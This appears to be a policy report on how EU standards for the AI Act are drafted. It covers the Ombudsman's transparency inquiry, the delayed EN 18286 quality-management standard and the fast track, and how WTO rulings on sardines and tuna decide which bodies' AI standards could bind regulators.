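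The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), began when two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the texts were under copyright, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. As Euronews (2024) reported, the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards were part of the law and people must be able to read the law.

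Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to extend this reasoning to how standards are drafted. It argued that if a standard is law, its drafting must meet the rule-of-law principles of openness and transparency, and that the Commission must ensure this because it oversees the process.

The Commission said that neither judgment applied that broadly. A harmonised standard has legal effects only after its reference appears in the Official Journal. Until then, following it gives a firm no presumption of conformity, so a draft is not part of EU law, and minutes and agendas never become part of it. When the Commission replied, it had not yet published a reference to any AI standard. The Commission also said that the EU's law on access to documents obliged it to refuse preparatory material, because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

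This is probably a correct reading of what the court decided, since both cases were about finished standards with references already in the Official Journal. But the Commission went further and said that, under the 2024 ruling, there could be no overriding public interest in the preparatory documents. The ruling establishes only that being part of the law is enough to create such an interest, not that nothing else could. A bill before the European Parliament is not law either, yet the EU's access rules favour wider access to legislative documents because citizens may want to influence the result.

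Anjinho made a similar point more cautiously on 30 April 2026, writing in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or participant lists. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to find out what legal instruments the Commission could use to require more openness.

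The commercial argument is also stronger for withholding drafts than for withholding the names of the drafters' employers. National bodies earn money from standards, so a leaked final draft might reduce their sales, although the Commission accepts that it must disclose the finished text once it becomes part of the law. Publishing a list of employers seems much less likely to reduce sales.

The access law covers documents that an EU institution holds, but CEN and CENELEC keep the minutes on their own platform. Even a favourable ruling might get the campaigners nothing if the Commission has no copy. However, Commission officials have logins to the platform, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. The Commission must therefore have had the drafts and its own comments on them. A new case about those documents would have a better chance than one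 about affiliations, which the platform does not record.

### Should industry hold the pen?

The Commission defended industry's central role on grounds of expertise and usability. Turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who understand the systems, many of whom work for companies that build AI. Companies are also the main users of the standards. If a committee of lawyers and campaigners wrote a requirement that no engineer could test, firms would ignore it and regulators couldn't enforce it. Natalia Giorgi, ETUC's representative, conceded that regulations would be even more complex if lawmakers had to set every technical detail.

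Public authorities also check the work. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. The Commission's own staff do the final check of the AI standards. For earlier standards, it relied on the consultancy EY, which has people on JTC 21. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, partly because ISO understood "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. One expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42 said that firms could have used the ISO definition to weigh human rights against profit, and that nobody on SC 42 had objected to it.

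That example also supports the other side, because a definition that looked like routine drafting contained a judgement about whose interests count, and only a few people were in a position to notice. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", including the risk to fundamental rights, so somebody has to decide, for example, how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) warned that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

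The Commission's checks are weakest on these judgements. In its checklist, the Commission tells drafters to avoid interpreting legal requirements and to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but a committee probably cannot make "acceptable" testable without interpreting it. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements, so a lenient threshold could pass if it fell within the range the law allows.

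Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, said drafts often start with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it and so shape the draft from the start. Shrishak also warned that a firm could follow every prescribed step for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

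The need for expertise is a good reason to include industry, but it does not justify an industry majority and has no bearing on whether the public may know who employs the drafters. The Commission's rules for its expert groups let companies join as organisations that openly represent their own interests, and require only people appointed in a personal capacity to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission nevertheless rejected applying these rules to the committee, saying the declarations would exclude AI companies. On publishing names and documents, it said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

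The objection to private drafting is much stronger for some parts of a standard than for others. A committee dominated by industry could write a good method for measuring error rates across groups of job applicants, but the maximum permitted difference in those rates is a political choice that a public authority could make. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" in some circumstances. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, although it was worried about JTC 21's delays and was considering guidance to fill the gap.

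### The decision

Anjinho closed the case 16 months after the complaint. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their standards before approving them, and was working to include more of civil society.

The campaigners had more success on openness. Anjinho stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, her office headlined its press release *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

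The Ombudsman can't compel an institution to act, but EU institutions follow her suggestions in 78% of cases, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). This time, however, the Commission would have to persuade two private organisations that consider their procedures their own business.

The Commission has some leverage over CEN and CENELEC. Its request for the AI standards already obliges them to report every six months on how they have involved small firms and civil society. A future request could also oblige them to publish the experts' affiliations, with the experts' consent. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, but they have reason to accept because such requests are a regular part of their work.

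## EN 18286, the first standard under the EU AI Act, and why it came late

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards that JTC 21 is now writing. The first to gain legal effect, EN 18286 on quality management, did so 41 months later. By then the EU had postponed the duties that the standard supports, and lawmakers cited the late standards as one reason.

### From request to citation

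The deadlines below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. Longterm Wiki is the source for the start of the public enquiry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) for the close of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* for the citation.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
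|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission sends its request | |
| April 2025 | First deadline passes | 23 |
| June 2025 | Commission amends the request | 2 |
| August 2025 | Second deadline passes | 2 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt a fast track | 2 |
| 30 October 2025 | Draft of EN 18286 goes to public enquiry | ½ |
| 11 June 2026 | National bodies' vote closes | 7½ |
| Late July 2026 | Publication | 1½ |
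| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal | 2½ |

BSI (2026), Britain's national standards body, still listed EN 18286 as unpublished at a webinar on 21 July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, 15 months after the first deadline. Citation, which gives a firm the presumption of conformity, came 18 months after that deadline.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. On that date EN 18286 was a few days old and had no legal effect, and none of the other standards was finished. Without the postponement, every provider would have had to show compliance in its own way.

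EN 18286 was late partly because the Commission's deadline was optimistic. SC 42 took 50 months to bring ISO/IEC 42001 from an advisory group to publication, while JTC 21 took 38 months from the Commission's request. The comparison is rough, since JTC 21 had existed for almost two years when the request arrived. Still, the Commission had allowed 23 months for standards in ten areas, less than half the time SC 42 spent on one document.

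### What EN 18286 requires

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company or other body that puts an AI system on the market, or into use, under its own name. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and EN 18286 is the standard for that article. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the AI system itself, such as those on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy. A firm that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its product meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

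Under CEN's October 2025 draft, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to list the legal requirements that apply to the software and write a strategy for meeting them. Its top management would have to adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities. Other clauses cover staff competence, testing, data, suppliers, later changes to the software, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An annex offers guidance on consulting people whose fundamental rights the product could affect. The committee may have changed parts of the draft before publication.

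Much of this resembles ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft has an annex that matches the two documents clause by clause. The definitions of risk and some other terms differ, though. In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the law, while the general quality standard, ISO 9001, includes what customers expect. BSI compared Article 17 with both ISO standards and found nothing in either on the compliance strategy the article requires.

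Clause 4.4.3.1 of the draft gives a good idea of how the standard works. For each requirement on the AI system, the provider must choose one or more of four ways to comply:

- a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal
- common specifications, which are technical requirements written by the Commission
- another standard
- another technical specification or solution, including one the provider develops itself

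The draft's example of the last option is a maker of AI fall detectors that relies on an in-house method based on a detailed risk assessment. When the Commission cited EN 18286, the first two options were not yet available for the system requirements. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work but sets no limits that the product must meet. The seller of hiring software could therefore follow the only cited standard fully and still have to decide for itself how accurate its rankings should be, then defend that choice to the authorities.

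### Why the work ran over

The standards bodies explained the delay in slides included in the papers of the Council of the EU. They said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus among so many interests took time, and that many of the experts on the committee had never drafted a standard. They also projected that the first standards would be ready in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and listed August 2026 as the start of the duties. Governments that saw the slides could therefore tell that the law might apply before the standards were ready.

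The scope was very wide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Several of these also raise questions about fundamental rights, in which most engineers have no training.

The committee also had to start before the law was finished. The Commission sent its request 14 months before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal, while the Parliament and the Council were still changing the text. It did not refer to the final Act until it amended the request in June 2025, when it linked the request to specific articles, including 9 to 15 and 17. The new deadline was only two months away, too little time for a committee that had just missed one by a wide margin.

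Drafting is also slow because the experts work for their employers or for themselves and fit it in around other duties. The Commission provides some funding. Its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, or roughly €8,000 each, for work on all kinds of digital standards, and the Commission has also made grants to CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards. This may pay for travel and some of the experts' time, but hardly for an engineer to spend a year on a draft.

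In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC reported at the time. Drafting alone let the committee use the Act's own concepts, but it was slower because more of the text had to be written from scratch. It is hard to say how much time this added. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a Substack post by adamleonsmith, notes that JTC 21's own draft reached its enquiry before an ISO/IEC text on logging that had achieved consensus earlier.

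Commission officials also reviewed the drafts late, in February 2025, only two months before the first deadline. That left little time to fix whatever they found wrong. An earlier review might have saved months, although in early 2024 there was no final Act to check the drafts against.

All of these causes could have delayed the standard without anyone acting in bad faith. A large committee of part-time volunteers, many of them beginners, had to turn an unfinished law about fundamental rights into technical requirements, by a deadline that looks unrealistic.

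### The fast track

On 30 September 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unconnected with the Commission's request. According to ETUC, the pause was to last until the public enquiry on the requested standards ended. Two weeks later the boards adopted further measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

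Normally, a working group drafts the text and tries to settle its members' objections. National standards bodies then vote and comment on the draft in the public enquiry, the working group revises it, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the result. The fast track changed this in two ways:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see them afterwards, "for information and final comments".
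- If national bodies approved a draft in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version, which JTC 21 would start on immediately after publication.

Several key people involved in the work opposed the fast track, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). One serious objection is that it gives up consensus. Consensus is the usual answer to the complaint that private committees lack democratic authority, because everyone affected had a chance to object and the committee had to deal with the objection. Under the fast track, most members of a working group only comment on a text someone else wrote.

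The second change may matter more to outsiders, because under the fast track, comments from the public enquiry cannot improve the version that firms will use first. A national body that likes most of a draft but finds one clause dangerous must either reject the whole text or accept the clause and hope for a correction later. By then, firms may have built their procedures around the clause, which would give them a reason to resist changing it.

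CEN and CENELEC defended the measure as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They also pointed out that each draft would still go to the working groups and to a public enquiry. A small group can be a sensible way to finish a text after years of discussion, and according to the officer who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, about five people wrote most of the text anyway. Setting comments aside is harder to defend, because it removes most of the consultation's effect.

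EN 18286 seems to have taken the normal route rather than the fast track. CEN's record shows a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, more than seven months after the enquiry began. The only cited standard therefore provides little evidence of how much time the fast track saves or how it affects quality.

### Where the other standards stand

As of the Parliament's last update, on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. Most of the list below comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Drafts carry the prefix "prEN".

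| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German comment period closed November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
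| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more. The published ones include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, a subject outside the ten areas. That helps explain why the boards wanted to stop new side projects.

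CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives May 2026 as the date of the logging draft. Risk management is probably the most important of the missing standards because so many other requirements depend on it. Germans could comment on the risk management draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. DIN charged at least €173.40 for a copy of the draft.

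EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards may take. Its German comment period ended on 20 April 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission cited the standard almost six months later. At that pace, it would cite the risk management standard in May 2027. The fast track could shorten this by removing the vote. But the Commission must also review the substance of each text, and it may find a standard on acceptable risk harder to approve than one on company procedures.

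### How late standards moved the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools, as an explanatory text published by the Austrian Parliament describes. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the duties to:

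- 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and law enforcement, a delay of 16 months
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, a delay of 12 months

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have started.

Recital 40 lists late standards as only one of the reasons. Common specifications, alternative guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were also late. The recital is awkward for the Commission, which writes the common specifications and guidance itself.

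The episode shows how a private committee can gain influence over when a law applies. The Commission's proposal would have made that influence direct, because JTC 21's progress would have helped decide the start date. Fixed dates weaken the influence but do not remove it, since lawmakers moved the original fixed date when the standards were not ready. A company that wanted more time could raise another objection in a working group without having to persuade any member of parliament, and outsiders could not tell whether the objection was sincere.

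The delay also has lasting effects, because a system already on the market when the duties start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is on the market by then, every other unit of the same type and model is exempt too. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply. The 16-month delay lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption, though AI products that change often may not keep it for long.

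Defenders of the postponement argue that firms need workable detail before they can comply. The Act requires providers to reduce risk to an acceptable level and achieve appropriate accuracy, but it does not define "acceptable" or "appropriate". Large companies can hire lawyers to interpret these terms, but a small one may spend heavily on procedures that the eventual standard makes useless. The lack of standards can also prevent manufacturers from assessing their own products, which some product safety laws allow as an alternative to paying an outside body. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer may use this option only after applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's system requirements.

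That is a good argument for some delay, but it doesn't show that the duties were impossible to apply. CEN's draft of EN 18286 says EU lawmakers write essential requirements so that firms can be assessed against them "even in the absence of harmonized standards". The Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 with only a voluntary code and no harmonised standard. The EU could have started the high-risk duties on time and told authorities to be lenient with firms that had made a reasonable effort. Firms would have had less certainty, but the start date would not have depended on the standards bodies.

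The amended Act makes the EU more dependent on standards. Lawmakers told the Commission to request, without undue delay, further documents that would help firms comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. Recital 21 says these documents should build on the harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal for both sets of laws, but none had been cited for the AI Act when the regulation passed.

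### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission bypass the committee and adopt common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver a text that departs from the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if the Official Journal lists no harmonised standard for the requirements in question and none is expected within a reasonable period. Representatives of the member states vote on the specifications.

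A firm that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard. It may use another method, but it must justify that its method is at least as good. News reports often call the specifications mandatory, which slightly overstates the obligation. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the matching specifications.

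CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline in 2025, which met one of the conditions for adopting common specifications. Yet MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering such specifications. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which relied on documents seen by Euractiv, reported that in January 2026 officials were planning non-binding guidelines as a stopgap.

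The Commission may have doubted that it could meet the last condition. Drafts were close to an enquiry, so CEN and CENELEC could say that the standards would arrive within a reasonable period, which the Act does not define. To write the specifications, the Commission would also have to find qualified people, and many of the best candidates already sit on JTC 21, so recruiting them would delay the standards further. And because the specifications would lapse once a standard replaced them, firms might have to change their procedures twice.

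*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), objects that the procedure for drafting common specifications is unclear, whereas European standards follow established steps for consultation and for alignment with international standards. The Board wants safeguards so that the Commission's specifications do not undermine the standards system. The criticism of the procedure is fair, but a government body that publishes its drafts and answers to a parliament could well be more open than JTC 21.

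The Commission's fallback of writing the rules itself puts little pressure on a standards committee, because the Commission is visibly reluctant to use it. The fallback would be more credible if officials prepared a short specification in parallel, perhaps only for the few political choices such as how much bias is acceptable, and named the date on which they would adopt it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has since proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation. But the proposal still has to pass the Parliament and the Council, and the first high-risk duties are due to start in December 2027. If the risk management standard is not ready by mid-2027, the Commission will again have to choose between writing the rules itself and asking for more time.

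## The sardines and tuna disputes: when a state must follow an international standard

The European Commission was applying EU law when it refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. But the EU is also a WTO member, and members have agreed to use international standards in their technical rules unless a standard would not achieve the rule's aim. Most of the law on that commitment comes from two disputes, one over sardines and one over tuna. The rulings help determine which bodies can write AI standards that limit a government's choices, even if that government had no part in writing them.

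### What Articles 2.4, 2.5 and 5.4 require

When a government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires the government to use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, "as a basis for" the regulation. The government may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its legitimate objectives, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

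Article 2.5 contains the presumption in favour of governments that follow international standards. It covers regulations that are "in accordance with" a standard, which probably requires more than using the standard as a basis. A country that adopted an international test for dangerous capabilities but set a stricter pass mark might satisfy Article 2.4 without getting the presumption.

Article 5.4 is the parallel rule for conformity assessment. When a government checks products, it must base its procedure on any relevant guides or recommendations from international standardising bodies. The exception is broader than the one in Article 2.4. A government may depart from a guide that is inappropriate for its own circumstances, for reasons that include national security and human safety, but it must explain why if another member asks. Article 5 has no equivalent of the presumption in Article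 2.5. A release test for AI models could fall under both rules, with Article 2.4 covering the limit a model must stay below and Article 5.4 covering how the laboratory measures it.

Wijkström and McDaniels, two WTO staff members, write in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (2013) that governments have to use international standards but have some choice about which standard to use and how. They say this mix of obligation and flexibility has caused friction in committee work, negotiations and litigation.

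### Sardines: what it means to follow a standard

A European regulation, applied since January 1990 according to the WTO's *European Communities* (2017), let companies use the name "preserved sardines" only for *Sardina pilchardus*, a species found mainly around European coasts. Peru exported a different species, *Sardinops sagax*.

In 1978 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, adopted a standard for tinned sardines. It reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species but allowed sellers of 20 others to use the word with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines". The EU banned even the qualified name. Peru requested consultations on 20 March 2001, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Peru won the case the following year.

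The EU's first defence was that its regulation was older than the TBT Agreement. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, held that Article 2.4 also covers existing regulations as long as they stay in force. The panel had pointed out that governments could otherwise escape the duty by regulating before a standard appeared. A country that introduces its own frontier safety test in 2027 may therefore have to revise it if ISO publishes a relevant standard in 2030.

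The next question was what "as a basis for" means. The EU argued that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough. The Appellate Body required a "very strong and very close relationship". It did not fully define that relationship, but it held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. The EU regulation banned names that the Codex standard allowed, so it was not based on that standard.

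Governments also cannot follow only the clauses they like. The EU adopted the Codex clause that reserved the plain name "sardines" for the European species, but argued that the clause on other species was irrelevant because its regulation did not deal with them. The Appellate Body rejected this argument, comparing it to saying that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16. By the same reasoning, if an international standard let developers test a model with either human experts or automated tests, a country that accepted only human experts would probably contradict it.

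Under the exception for unsuitable standards, the panel had required the EU to prove that the Codex standard was ineffective or inappropriate, but the Appellate Body reversed this and put the burden on Peru. A complaining country must show both that the standard can achieve the regulator's objectives and that it is a suitable way to do so. Peru doubted that regulators would give complainants the information they need. The Appellate Body replied that members must assume each other's good faith, and that a complainant can ask for an explanation under Article 2.5, use the national enquiry point that every member must set up, and learn more during the case.

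Peru met that burden because the EU's reasoning depended on a factual claim that the evidence did not establish. Peru accepted that the EU's aims of protecting consumers, keeping the market transparent and ensuring fair competition were legitimate. But qualified names would defeat those aims only if European shoppers thought "sardines" meant the European species alone. The panel looked at dictionaries, national regulations and a letter from a British consumer group, and was not persuaded that shoppers did. A government that rejected an AI standard because it misses a dangerous capability would need test results to support that claim, even though the complainant has the burden of proof.

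The EU's last argument was that an international standard counts only if the standards body adopted it by consensus. The 1991 ISO/IEC vocabulary includes consensus in its definition of a standard. The TBT Agreement's definition omits it, and an explanatory note says the agreement also covers documents not based on consensus. The Appellate Body concluded that the negotiators had omitted it deliberately, but added that standards bodies remain free to require consensus in their own work. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reports that the EU also objected that only a small number of countries had approved the Codex standard, but the EU still lost the case.

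On this reading, a standard could create duties for a country that voted against it. This is less settled than in 2002, because the Appellate Body later left open whether an international standard must be based on consensus.

### Tuna: who can issue an international standard

In the sardines case, both sides agreed that the Codex Commission was an international standards body. The tuna case, decided in 2012, was partly about what makes a body international. *Tuna–Dolphin II*, by Crowley and Howse, describes Mexico's challenge to American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels. The United States denied the label to tuna caught by encircling dolphins with nets, a common method in Mexico's fleet. A regional treaty on dolphin conservation defined "dolphin-safe" more permissively, allowing the method if no dolphin was killed or seriously injured. Mexico said this definition was an international standard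 that the United States should have used.

The panel agreed that the standard Mexico relied on was an international standard, but found that Mexico had not shown it would achieve the American objectives at the level of protection the United States had chosen. On appeal, the WTO's Appellate Body found that the standard was not international, and so did not need to review the finding on effectiveness. It held that an international standard must come from an international body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.

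A "body" needs specific tasks and a defined composition, but not a constitution or an administration of its own. Standardisation need not be its main work, and developing a single standard may be enough. Recognition is harder to establish. WTO members must at least know, or have reason to expect, that the body writes standards. Recognition is easier to show when more countries take part, but the participants' own recognition may not be enough, because the resulting duties apply to every WTO member.

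The regional treaty did not meet the openness requirement. Countries whose ships fished in the area could sign it during an initial period, but others could join later only by invitation. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The Appellate Body said this would be true only if any country that expressed interest was invited automatically, whereas here the existing parties had to agree by consensus. A body must also stay open at every stage of drafting, and its entry rules must not disadvantage some members in law or in practice.

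*Tuna* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, points out that this test is so strict that even the WTO would fail it, presumably because new members have to negotiate their way in. The post argues that informal standards now need a broader consensus among those affected than formal treaties do, and that this is an improvement. The strictness is justified because a country can have duties under a standard it had no part in writing, whereas it usually has none under a treaty it hasn't joined.

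### The six principles

The Appellate Body drew its idea of openness partly from a decision the TBT Committee had adopted by consensus in 2000. The full text is in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017). International standards bodies should observe six principles:

- **Transparency:** they announce new projects early, publish their work programmes, and allow enough time for written comments and take them into account.
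- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from proposing a project to voting on the result.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** standards respond to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments, and where possible specify performance rather than design.
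- **Coherence:** bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
- **Development dimension:** bodies take account of the constraints on developing countries and look for tangible ways to help them participate, so that the process does not exclude them in practice.

The sardines panel had called this decision "a policy statement of preference". But ten years later the Appellate Body held that it could count as a "subsequent agreement" under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because every WTO member sits on the committee and the decision came after the treaty. This means judges can use the decision to interpret the TBT Agreement.

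A principle's effect on a case depends on how closely it bears on the treaty term in dispute. The Appellate Body used the openness principle to interpret the word "open", and said that following the principles would make it easier to show that a body's work is recognised. Japan had argued that no document should count as an international standard if the body that wrote it disregarded the six principles, but the Appellate Body did not go that far. It is therefore unclear whether a standard would count if the body that wrote it met five of the principles but did little for developing countries.

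### Tobacco guidelines and the limits of vague advice

Australia's 2018 dispute over plain cigarette packets showed that wide participation is not enough if a text is too vague. To gain the presumption in Article 2.5, Australia argued that its law followed international standards, namely guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in the WTO Panel's Decision* (Zhou, 2019) reports that the panel considered this argument at length.

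Third World Network reports that the panel found that the guidelines offered important guidance, but that Australia had not shown they were a "standard" for plain packaging. One difficulty may be their wording. Tobacco in Australia's *WHO FCTC in an Australian context* quotes them as saying that governments "should consider adopting measures" to restrict logos, colours and promotional information. A regulator can follow that advice by considering plain packaging and deciding against it.

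Australia won without the presumption, but the guidelines still helped. Linklaters (2018) notes that the panel treated them as a source of scientific information, and that in this role they mattered as much as the treaty itself. The case also shows that a complainant relying on Article 2.4 must prove its claim, while a government that wants the benefit of Article 2.5 must show that it followed an international standard.

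Many international texts on AI would probably be treated the same way. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) observes that most state principles, which are hard to turn into legal obligations or to check for compliance. The OECD's principles, for example, call for AI that is robust, secure and safe, but they don't specify which test a regulator should require. A government could cite them as evidence of what experts consider important, but they would be weak support for a claim that its own test follows an international standard.

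### Which AI bodies could bind regulators

If an AI model counts as a good, these rulings can be used to sort the bodies that write AI safety documents. A document is "binding" here if regulators would have to use it as a basis for their rules, subject to the exception for unsuitable standards.

| Author | Can every WTO member take part? | Could the text bind regulators? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Yes, on paper, through national bodies | Yes |
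| ITU | Almost all can, as member states | Yes |
| IEEE | Individuals and organisations can join, without national delegations | Possibly |
| Frontier Model Forum | No, it is for companies | No |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | No, it is a small group of governments | Not in its present form |
| EU code of practice | No, it is an EU document | No |

ISO and IEC have the strongest case for counting as international standardising bodies. The TBT Agreement takes much of its vocabulary from them, so it would be hard to argue that WTO members do not recognise their work. Any member country can in principle take part through its national standards body. The best objection would be that ISO and IEC are not open in practice, and fall short on the development dimension, because many countries can't afford to take part.

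ITU also has a good case. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, by 2024 it had published more than 100 AI standards and was developing 120 more, both about three times SC 42's figures. On a strict reading, ITU might still not qualify, because Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to ITU, though a panel would probably be reluctant to disqualify a UN agency for that reason. A more practical problem is that ITU and SC 42 could publish different standards on the same subject. Article 2.4 does not rank them, so a regulator could presumably choose the one it preferred.

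The United States and Europe have long disagreed about whether bodies like IEEE qualify. Many American standards bodies admit members from anywhere but have no national delegations. Weiss (2016), writing on the website of ASTM, one such body, argues that under the 2000 decision a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body. ASTM has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The treaty gives the argument some support because it lists no approved organisations, which the Appellate Body took as a sign that the negotiators wanted to encourage new ones. But the Appellate Body also said that a standard's international character depends mainly on the body that approves it. IEEE would have to show that its members' countries recognise its work and that a national standards body could join on equal terms.

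The Frontier Model Forum is an association of companies that build frontier models. No government or national standards body can join, so its guidance on testing cannot bind regulators by itself. But its members can offer the same text to SC 42 through the national bodies they belong to. If the national bodies approved the text, it would become an ISO standard, and even countries with no frontier developer would have to take it into account.

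The network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, started in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. It probably has more expertise in frontier testing than any other public group. Its informal structure is not a problem, because the Appellate Body requires only a "body". But as long as countries cannot join simply by asking, the network is in much the same position as the dolphin treaty. If it automatically admitted any WTO member's institute, a single widely accepted testing standard might be enough for it to qualify. But its members may not want to share sensitive test methods for biological or cyber weapons with every government.

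The EU code of practice is not an international standard because other countries have no right to take part in approving it. EN 18286 and the rest of JTC 21's work don't qualify either, since CEN and CENELEC are regional bodies. A 2003 agreement between the European standards bodies and the European Commission repeats the WTO principles of openness and transparency, but following those principles does not make a regional body international. Firms that follow a harmonised standard can be presumed to comply with EU law, but the EU can't use that standard to claim the presumption in Article 2.5.

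Only ISO, IEC, ITU and perhaps IEEE could therefore write a standard for frontier AI models that binds regulators today. The institutes and the developers know the most about testing these models, but they would have to work through those bodies.

### Could another country challenge the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001?

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. It found "foundational differences" in the two texts' concepts of risk and in the purposes of their management systems. The standard's system serves an organisation's own objectives, while the Act's is meant to make a provider comply with the law.

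A country might complain that its AI companies, which already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, now need a second management system to sell in Europe. It would probably challenge Article 17 rather than EN 18286, because the standard is voluntary and therefore not a technical regulation. The TBT Agreement's code of good practice sets a similar duty for voluntary standards and explicitly accepts "an insufficient level of protection" as a reason to depart from an international standard.

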